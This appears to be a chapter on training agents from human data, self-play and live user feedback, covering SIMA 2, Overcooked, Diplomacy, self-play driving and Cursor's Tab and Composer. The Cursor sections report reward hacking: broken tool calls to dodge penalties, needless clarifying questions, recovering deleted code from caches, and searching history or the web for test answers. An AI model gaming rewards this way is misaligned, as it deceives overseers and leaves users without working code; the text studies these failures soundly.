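Google DeepMind later trained agents in commercial video games as well as in its own simulated rooms. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini, the company's family of AI models that process language and images. The agent sees the game screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and can talk to the user, including to clarify an ambiguous request. The Playhouse is one of its training environments.

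Most of the training data still come from people. Some played in pairs, with an instructor and a helper, as in the Playhouse. Others played alone and described their actions afterwards. These descriptions are less informative about intentions because they didn't cause the actions. Gemini added examples of reasoning and dialogue, but its general knowledge was no substitute for training on game data. Without that data, a small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of the automatic tests and a larger one on 7.0%.

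After imitation, SIMA 2 practised on tasks that came with a program for checking success. Human participants proposed most of the tasks, but code supplied the reward, as it had for the Playhouse agent that did badly with people's requests. SIMA 2 did much better. It succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players, both in automatic tests and when five people rated each video. It may have done better than the Playhouse agent because it practised a far wider range of tasks or because it began with Gemini's grasp of language.

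The team then tested whether SIMA 2 could improve without new demonstrations. In ASKA, a Viking survival game the agent had not trained on, one Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, based on whether it completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of at least 50 counted as success. The team had adjusted the scoring model's instructions until its scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of videos in a small dataset. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts.

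The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players. But Gemini supplied the scores for both training and evaluation, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning what Gemini rates highly.

After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini proposed, the team also had people guide it through the game. It got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. This is stronger evidence of new skills, because the game itself determines whether a player has built a shelter. In a separate experiment, the agent practised in city scenes created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. Its scores also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, but Gemini again assigned the scores.

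Unlike the recorded instructor in the Playhouse method, Gemini can change a task while the agent is playing. It can also rate behaviour in a new game without millions of new human marks. But the team matched Gemini's ratings to human choices on only a small set of videos. As the agent learns to do things unlike those in the videos, Gemini may agree with people less often. To find out, developers would have to ask people to compare videos of the improved agent and check those choices against Gemini's scores.

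## Overcooked and Diplomacy: agents trained without people, then paired with them

SIMA 2 still began with recordings of people. Other agents train by self-play, with no human data. This has worked very well in chess, Go and poker. It works less well in games that involve cooperation, such as the cooking game Overcooked and the board game Diplomacy, where researchers have paired self-play agents with people.

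### What self-play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A minimax strategy makes the player's worst possible result as good as it can be. If that worst result is v, then by definition

average payoff against any opponent ≥ v.

In a balanced game v is 0, so a player with this strategy doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move a third of the time breaks even against everyone, even someone who always plays rock, so the strategy is safe but not the best reply to a weak opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that sound self-play algorithms converge to such a strategy. With enough computing power and memory, these algorithms could in principle solve any finite game of this kind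 without human data.

The guarantee doesn't hold in cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch where both score 8 if its partner makes the right move, but the person makes the wrong move and both get 1, the worst result available.

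Partners can fail to coordinate even if neither makes a mistake. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass if they both keep left or both keep right, but they block each other if they follow different conventions. Copies of the same agent share their conventions automatically, so self-play doesn't penalise strange ones. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. The agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. More computing power doesn't solve this. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that an agent that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not speak English.

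### Overcooked with a cloned partner

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens that require different kinds of coordination. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for instance, the cooks block each other unless both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise.

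The team trained some agents by self-play and others in a group of three that learned together, with modified copies of the best agent replacing the worst. For a third kind, the team first recorded about 16 games between two people in each kitchen and trained a clone to imitate the players in half of the recordings. It then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to score highly with this clone. In most kitchens the agent practised with itself first and switched to the clone gradually, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let it do all the work.

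A second clone, trained on the other half of the recordings, served as the test partner. The agents that had trained only with other agents scored very well with their usual partners, but with this clone they struggled to score even as well as an agent that simply imitated people. The agent that had trained with the first clone did much better.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a clone earned the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of its rivals in the other two. In some cases, people scored more with it than pairs of people had scored together. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) after the team excluded 41 games, including ones where the person did nothing or mostly got in the agent's way. With those games included,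 the advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

Self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. But people learned to work around such habits, for example by stepping aside when an agent would take only one route to the serving counter. The clone used for testing couldn't learn during a game, which Carroll and colleagues suspect is why the agents differed more in simulation than with real people.

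The clone's quality also mattered. Training with it helped less in the two kitchens where it predicted people poorly, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. A planning program that relied on an inaccurate clone did worse still and often got stuck in loops.

The clone also behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may have helped just by taking the agent into more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training one agent on many different kitchens and seeing whether self-play then worked better.

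### Varied partners instead of human data

Two years later, a DeepMind team showed that an agent could learn to cooperate with people without any human data in its training. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their method fictitious co-play:

1. They train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. They save three versions of each, taken before training, about halfway to its final score, and at the end.
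3. They train a new agent with all 96 saved versions as partners. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Agents with different starting points can settle on different conventions, and the early versions behave like unskilled players. When the team trained the new agent without the early versions, it and a clone of human players delivered 4.7 soups per game instead of 10.6.

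The researchers then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with several kinds of agent. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained with a cloned human partner. People also preferred it to each alternative, though its lead over the clone-trained agent was narrow (p = 0.047). Some preferences did not show up in the scores. People delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with agents from a group that had learned together, but they clearly preferred the clone-trained one.

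This is good evidence that an agent doesn't need human recordings to cooperate with people, but weaker evidence that such recordings are inferior. Strouse and colleagues collected only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of them for the training partner. Human data also played a small part in designing fictitious co-play, since the team chose the number of partners by testing agents with a human clone.

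Later researchers looked for better ways to vary the partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents trained to find conventions that differ from one another. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its method was the only one with a higher average score than people paired with an expert human. More recent work still includes tests with real players. *CooT* (2025) reports a test with 36 people, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports an online study in which participants rated how well they and the agent had worked as a team.

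Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, train an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. They also train it to predict the game's next step, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, their agent earned the highest average score of six methods, including fictitious co-play, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and most of the other agents had. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

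Zhang and colleagues also describe work by Jha and colleagues that resembles the test Carroll's team suggested. Jha's team found that a single self-play agent trained across many kitchens could cooperate with people it had never met, so some of the benefit of a human clone may come from variety. But variety of kitchens wasn't always enough. In a simpler game, where two agents must meet at the same goal, this approach earned about half as much as the new method when both the partner and the layout were unfamiliar. The study with people didn't include an agent trained with a human clone, so it doesn't show whether human recordings would improve the new method further.

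All these agents also had the advantage of being trained for the same goal as their human partners, which was to deliver soup. Strouse and colleagues paid their participants 10 cents for each one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent adds onions anyway, which spoils the person's plan and produces soups that earn no reward. Its training partners differed in skill and habits, but they had all been trained with the same reward. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and cannot infer what people prefer. They suggest using human preference data to adjust or filter agents before release.

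### Diplomacy and the price of departing from human play

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. An order can support another player's army, and players can rarely win without such help, although only one of them can win. The "no-press" version forbids messages, so players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

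*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where the minimax guarantee applies. In the seven-player game, a single DORA agent did no better than average against six agents based on human data. When one agent based on human data played six DORA agents, it lost badly. DORA had learned a way of playing that worked among its copies but differed radically from how humans play.

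The 2022 Diplomacy team kept self-play but charged the agent for departing from human behaviour. They cloned a policy τ from human games and had the agent maximise

expected value − λ × D(π‖τ).

Here π is the agent's policy and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions of π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)). It is 0 if the two policies are identical and large if the agent often chooses actions that people almost never choose. λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for that difference.

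If each action a has a fixed value Q(a), the solution is simple. Shifting a little probability from one action to another must not improve the total, which is only possible if Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) is the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ),

where ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The agent starts with the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value. A large λ leaves it close to the clone, and a λ near 0 makes it choose the most valuable action almost every time.

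Suppose the household assistant meets a person in a corridor. In self-play it has learned that keeping left is worth 1.0 and keeping right 0.9, perhaps because left is slightly quicker. These values hold only if both keep to the same side, and a mismatch is worth 0. People keep left 20% of the time and right 80%. At λ = 1, left has a weight of 0.2 × e^1.0 = 0.54 and right has 0.8 × e^0.9 = 1.97, so the assistant keeps left about 22% of the time.

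| λ | Chance that the assistant keeps left | Average result with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 0.20 |

The assistant does worse with people as λ falls, because its values are calculated for a partner who always goes along with it. With a real person, keeping left is worth 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 and keeping right is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the assistant used these values, it would keep right almost always at λ = 0.01 and average 0.72. The penalty helps when the values are wrong, but an agent with realistic values hardly needs it for its own choices.

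Bakhtin and colleagues make use of this. During training, every simulated player pays some price for departing from human play, so the agent, called Diplodocus, learns what its moves are worth among human-like players. When it plays, it assumes that the others have values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. (On the first turn it uses higher values, including 0.01 for itself, to produce more varied and human-like openings.)

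Without a penalty, self-play made one agent drift away from human moves even though it started as a human clone. It averaged 15% of the points in games among a mix of agents, compared with 28% and 29% for two versions of Diplodocus. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies a similar penalty and keeps the same human clone as the reference throughout, to stop the agent from drifting away from human conventions.

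The Diplomacy team then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, so an equal share of the points would be about 14%. The people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | Training | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
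| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but some simulated players paid a much lower price | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best response to a human clone | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking adjusts for the strength of opponents and includes everyone who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues say the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, so the evidence that human data helped is stronger than the evidence for Diplodocus's way of using it. BRBot's weakness may be that it trained with clones, which blunder more often than people do.

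Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three judged a version of Diplodocus to be the strongest, and all three named a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. The team collected these stated preferences after training and didn't use them as a reward. In both Diplomacy and Carroll's Overcooked experiment, the agents learned how people play from human data, but the rules of the game determined what counted as success.

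### Driving learned from simulated traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) describes a driving policy trained by self-play on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic, without any human driving data. The simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The policy beat earlier systems on three independent benchmarks, even though driving looks like a hard case for self-play because drivers constantly have to guess what others will do. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

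In these tests, the policy drove among recorded human drivers, who couldn't react to it. The result shows that self-play can train a policy to drive well in recorded human traffic, which is more than the Diplomacy results would suggest. One reason may be that driving already has many settled conventions, such as which side of the road to use. Another is that Gigaflow varied the simulated drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) attributes Gigaflow's success to training under many different reward settings, which produces many driving styles, much as fictitious co-play produces many kinds of cook. In that paper's experiments, long self-play training without this variety didn't prepare a policy for traffic that behaved differently from copies of itself.

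Attempts to build on Gigaflow have had mixed results. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that skills learned in simulation carried over to real-world observations after light adaptation of the system's perception. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and intended for its streets. They got through intersections without collisions in the researchers' test scenarios and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they performed worse than Gigaflow on two benchmarks and ignored stop signs. They also relied too much on other cars to cooperate, as one would expect from policies that had only driven among copies of themselves. The researchers have not yet deployed them in real traffic.

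Other teams have added some human data back into training. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards a self-play policy for staying close to a model of human driving, because a policy that only maximises reward may behave unpredictably around people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) accept that simulation is a cheap substitute for collecting large amounts of human driving data. But they warn that pure self-play can produce effective but alien conventions, and they use a small set of demonstrations to prevent this. As in Diplomacy, most of the practice comes from simulation, and a human reference keeps the conventions close to those people use.

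### The "Era of Experience" and rewards that code can check

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect the next generation of agents to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They contrast this with an "era of human data", in which developers train models on human-written text and then refine them with expert examples and preferences. Their proposal goes beyond self-play in games because the agents would learn by acting in the real world.

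It also lets people help decide what counts as success. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) explains that an agent could adjust its reward function as the user gives feedback and their goals change, adding some measurements and dropping others. For example, an assistant might start by maximising the hours its user sleeps. If the user complains that they no longer see their friends in the evening, the assistant could add time with friends to the reward. The user wouldn't have to rate every suggestion, but the assistant would still depend on them to notice that hours of sleep was an incomplete proxy. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton also argue that constant interaction could make agents safer, because they could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust.

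*The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, disputes that this is enough. It argues that ordinary debugging will keep working for systems like OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason. If such a model can learn that a correct mathematical answer is good, it can also learn that flagrant lying is bad, since both signals are readily available. The post is concerned with future systems in which reinforcement learning has a much more central and powerful role. The sleep example suggests one difficulty. If the user's complaints change the reward, an agent that already earns reward easily can protect it by discouraging complaints, and a capable agent may be better at that than at improving the user's life. Silver and Sutton's adjustment works only if users keep reporting honestly how things are going.

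A program can calculate an automatically checkable reward without asking anyone. Examples are rewards for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, a win at chess, or software that passes its tests. Such rewards are easy to apply millions of times, but a single number gives little information about what went wrong. Microsoft describes a method called Experiential Reinforcement Learning, in which the environment returns text as well as a number after the agent's first attempt. The agent reflects on that feedback and uses it to revise its behaviour.

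A program can also check the wrong thing. In the 2026 Tartu experiments, some policies learned to earn the reward at traffic-light stop lines without driving as the designers intended. More practice under the same reward would only have made them better at exploiting it. Similar problems appear in language tasks and customer service. The Playhouse agent's six scripted rewards left it unprepared for people's requests, and a rule-based score can count a customer service conversation as a success when the user does not.

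## Cursor's coding assistants: learning from what users accept, keep and say next

Coding suits automatically checkable rewards because a program can run the code and its tests. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI assistants, uses such rewards for much of its training. It also trains on whether customers accept the assistants' suggestions, whether they keep the edits, and what they write back when something is wrong. Cursor turns these responses into rewards within hours.

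The company has described this for two products. Tab, the subject of a September 2025 account, is an autocomplete tool. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, it predicts the next change and may display it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Composer, described in March 2026, is an agent that takes a written request, reads files, runs commands and edits code. Both learn through the same loop:

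1. Cursor deploys a version of the model to its users.
2. The editor records how they respond.
3. Software converts the responses into rewards.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights.
5. Cursor deploys the new version and starts again. Composer first has to pass a set of automatic tests.

One round took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab and about five hours for Composer.

### A reward for staying quiet

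Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and a wrong suggestion interrupts the user's thinking. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, points out that even a perfect model sometimes couldn't know what the user was about to do. Tab therefore has to learn when to show nothing.

One solution is a separate filter. Jain cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, which found that Copilot used a small model to score each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's developers preferred to change the model that writes the suggestions, so that it would stop producing bad ones.

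They illustrate their approach with a simplified reward. Tab earns +0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward is +0.15 at p = 0.4, so Tab should show the suggestion, but −0.15 at p = 0.1, so it should show nothing. To use any other threshold t, a developer can set the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, which makes the average p − t. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more changes.

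The model learns about p from users' responses, but Cursor chose the threshold, t. With t at 25%, one welcome suggestion makes up for three unwelcome ones. Someone who hates interruptions might prefer 50%, where each unwelcome suggestion cancels a welcome one.

### Why the loop needs fresh responses

Tab learns from this reward by a policy gradient method. Let θ stand for the network's weights, π(a|s,θ) for the probability that it takes action a in state s, and R(s,a) for the reward. The average reward is J(θ), and the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the weights to increase it:

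∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s,θ) × R(s,a)].

For each recorded action, the algorithm computes the change in the weights that would make that action more probable. It multiplies each change by the action's reward and averages the results. The resulting update makes actions with positive rewards more probable and actions with negative rewards less probable. This doesn't require a model of how users decide, because the formula uses only the rewards they gave.

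Suppose Tab shows a suggestion half the time, with the probability set by a single weight through a logistic (S-shaped) curve. In 100 such situations, it shows the suggestion 50 times. Users accept 20 and reject 30, an acceptance rate of p = 0.4. When Tab shows the suggestion, ∇ log π is 1 minus the probability of showing it, or 0.5. The acceptances contribute 20 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 7.5, the rejections contribute 30 × 0.5 × (−0.25) = −3.75, and the 50 times Tab shows nothing contribute 0. The average over all 100 situations is +0.0375, so the algorithm makes the suggestion more probable. If users had accepted only 5 of the 50, the average would be −0.0375, and the algorithm would make the suggestion less probable.

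The formula is correct only if the current policy chose the actions. Suppose later updates cut the chance of showing this suggestion to 10%, but the developer reuses the old batch. The batch contains 50 showings where the new policy would have produced about 10, so the estimate is five times too large. The update would still point the right way if there were only one suggestion, but with thousands, the old batch overstates some and understates others, and the combined update may make the policy worse. A developer who saved the old probabilities can reweight the records, but reweighting can't show how users would respond to a suggestion that the old version never made. Cursor therefore gives each new version to users and collects new responses.

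The method also requires the policy to vary its behaviour. Showing no suggestion always earns a reward of 0, so Tab has to show some doubtful suggestions to learn whether users would accept them. When training on live use, customers put up with this experimentation while they work.

Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. He gives neither the accept rate itself nor a margin of error. If the 28% is a relative increase and users made as many requests as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model mostly stopped showing suggestions that people would have rejected. This is what the reward was designed to do, and it spares users some interruptions, but it doesn't show that the accepted suggestions were any better.

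### Composer and its five-hour loop

Composer learns mainly in simulated programming environments. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training tasks that run in close imitations of real Cursor sessions, with rewards for code that is correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the user who directs the work is much harder to simulate than the computer that runs Composer's commands. A user simulator could take that person's place, but its errors would become part of the training.

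The live loop uses real people instead. Each round collects billions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process, from conversations with the current version, because users' responses are a noisy guide to quality. Before deployment, the new version must not do significantly worse on tests that include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers' sessions. The task descriptions are short and vague, as real requests often are.

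In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor measures the quality of an agent's work in live tests. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's next message and judges whether they were satisfied. It treats moving on to the next feature as a good sign and pasting in a stack trace (the report a program produces when it crashes) as a bad one. Users reveal their preferences by keeping code and state them by complaining, although a language model has to interpret the complaints.

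Jackson and colleagues used an A/B test to evaluate an improved version of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

In this test, real customers responded to the new version's own output while doing their own work, which is closer to normal use than the Playhouse tests were. But the company reported these figures without sample sizes, margins of error or the rates before the change. The first two measures also resemble the responses the loop appears to reward, so the test shows that training improved roughly what it was meant to improve. Some of the drop in complaints might come from the faster replies.

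### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken tool calls. A tool call is an instruction in a fixed format that other software carries out, such as to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer received no negative reward when it issued one on a task it would probably fail.

For example, suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call has no effect on training, as if it had earned 0. Training never rewards the broken call directly, but every failure makes an honest attempt less probable, and the broken call becomes more probable because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data and counting them as failures.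 In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, so the honest attempt would be the better choice.

The second exploit looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose anything for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Developers do want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward contained nothing that ever made asking a worse choice than a risky edit. Jackson and colleagues write that, if they had done nothing, the rate of editing would have dropped precipitously. They noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward until the rate stabilised, though they don't give the new formula. (Chat assistants can learn a similar habit of needless questions from simulated users.)

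Tab's reward is also 0 when it shows no suggestion, but this is intentional. It is reasonable for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But a programmer who asked Composer to fix a bug still has the bug after Composer asks a needless question.

In the off-switch game, asking a question was useful because the agent could act on the answer. A reward for Composer could likewise credit a question with the result of the edit that follows it, minus a penalty for taking the user's time. Suppose a kept edit earns +1 and a rejected one −1. If an answer raises the chance of a good edit from 50% to 90%, the average reward rises from 0 to 0.8, which is more than enough to justify the interruption. If it raises the chance from 90% to 92%, the gain is only 0.04, and Composer should just make the edit.

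### Do real users make exploits easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues say that live training increases the risk of such exploits but makes them harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving and want to get something done, so each attempted exploit effectively becomes a bug report.

Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, reports that live tests catch changes that look correct to an automatic grader but feel worse to a developer. Cursor tracks several measures at once and looks for consistent changes across them. An exploit that raises one measure may lower another. Users also provide measures that a simulated task lacks, such as whether they kept the code.

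The company's two examples support the claim less well. Cursor found the needless questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken calls. The programmers who received the questions could see that Composer hadn't edited anything, but the reward didn't penalise Composer for this, so training continued to encourage the habit. Jackson and colleagues argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, which it doesn't when a model exploits it.

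Cursor has also caught exploits in training that involved no users. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model in training must rebuild it so that the tests pass. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both exploits with automated monitoring tools.

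*Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk by a Cursor engineer (Robinson, 2026), adds that models taking public coding tests searched the project's history for the solution or looked online for copies of the test. When the company's researchers discovered this, they hid the history and restricted which websites the models could visit. During Composer 2's simulated training, monitoring also showed that the model had begun writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and the developers could add a reward to discourage such habits.

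In nearly all these cases, somebody found the exploit by looking at what the model did instead of at its score, which is possible with or without users. Live training gives developers more evidence to examine, but customers have to put up with an exploit until someone notices it. The five-hour loop can deliver a new exploit as quickly as a repair.

### Learning from the next message

An accept or reject gives the algorithm one number for the whole suggestion. A written reply can identify the part that was wrong and say what the user wanted. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, examined how often people send such replies in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had a language model sort the users' messages:

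| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.3% |

People sent a revised request or correction about 21 times as often as praise, so a system that learned only from explicit approval would miss most of their feedback.

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In one version, a model reads the user's follow-up and rewrites the answer that prompted it. If someone asked for more statistics, the rewrite adds them. The rewrite and the original then form a pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to this pair without a separate reward model. An answer's score is

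r = β ln(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)),

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets how strongly a change in probability affects the score. Training makes the rewrite more probable, and the original less so, compared with the starting model. The method also adds a summary of the user's past conversations to the prompt, so that the model can learn that one person likes analogies and another wants short answers.

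A second version handles requests that received no follow-up. The model generates 64 answers, and a reward model given the user's summary picks the best and the worst as a training pair.

An LLM judge, given the user's summary, compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 31.3% of the comparisons, and the model trained on user-guided rewrites won 54.9%. A model trained on fresh answers written without the users' follow-ups won 47.3%, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on those follow-ups. Ten people also judged 50 answers each and preferred the two RLHI models to the starting model 73% and 74% of the time. They were recruited to assess other people's conversations, so the study doesn't show what the original users would have thought.

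To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers with ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. A complaint in their data may therefore refer to a fault in the ChatGPT answer they removed.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the reply without writing a new answer. Their method asks how probable each token of the original answer would have been if the model had known what the user would say next. For the token y_i, the conversation so far x and the user's next message o, it calculates

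A_i = ln(π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)).

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer "YES or NO". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user writes back "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.70, and gives it 0.77 once the prompt includes the complaint. Its A is then about +0.1. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.60 and now has 0.03. Its A is about −3. (The probabilities are invented for illustration.)

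The method replaces R with A_i in the policy gradient, so every token gets its own reward. The model keeps "YES" and learns to stop there. A thumbs-down for the whole answer would also have made "YES" less likely, even though the user didn't object to it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 conversations from a curated part of WildChat, where users had often asked for corrections. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five measures:

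| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved a lot on AlpacaEval but got worse at mathematics and coding. Still, the user's reply seems to add something that the recorded answers alone do not. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the recorded answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those answers came from weaker models, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

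The method could also adapt a model to one person. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to write for someone who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, it beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. A language model played the user and judged the answers, so real people might prefer the adapted model less often.

The method can use hints that no user wrote. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly by inserting a short reminder at the point where the model had gone wrong, such as a list of the available tools just before a call to a tool that didn't exist. Training then moved the model's probabilities without the reminder towards those it had with the reminder. This training signal also identifies where the model made the mistake, but the correction reflects what the developers want.

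### Noisy and mischievous replies

The choice of data matters. With random conversations, the gain on AlpacaEval fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and the mathematics and coding score dropped below where it started. Jin and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed the filters that discarded poor rewrites and low-quality examples. The gain on their user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5, and the gain on standard tests fell from 17.7 to 3.3. They blame low-quality prompts, harmful feedback and complaints that contradict the user's earlier request. Filtering relied on a reward model, so some of what the final model learned about quality may have come from the reward model instead of the users' replies.

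Kleine Buening and colleagues' method has some natural protection against irrelevant messages. When a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27\*4?", the question hardly changes the probability of anything in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. But a request to make the email more formal gives strongly negative values to words like "Hey" and "Just".

This protection doesn't cover relevant replies from users with bad intentions. If a user keeps pressing for an answer the model should refuse, the model may assign the refusal a lower probability after reading the user's next message, and training would then make the model less likely to refuse. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. They suggest adding principles to the prompt for how the model should interpret replies. Someone would have to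 write those principles, so the result would again depend partly on the judgement of someone other than the users.

### Faults that appear later

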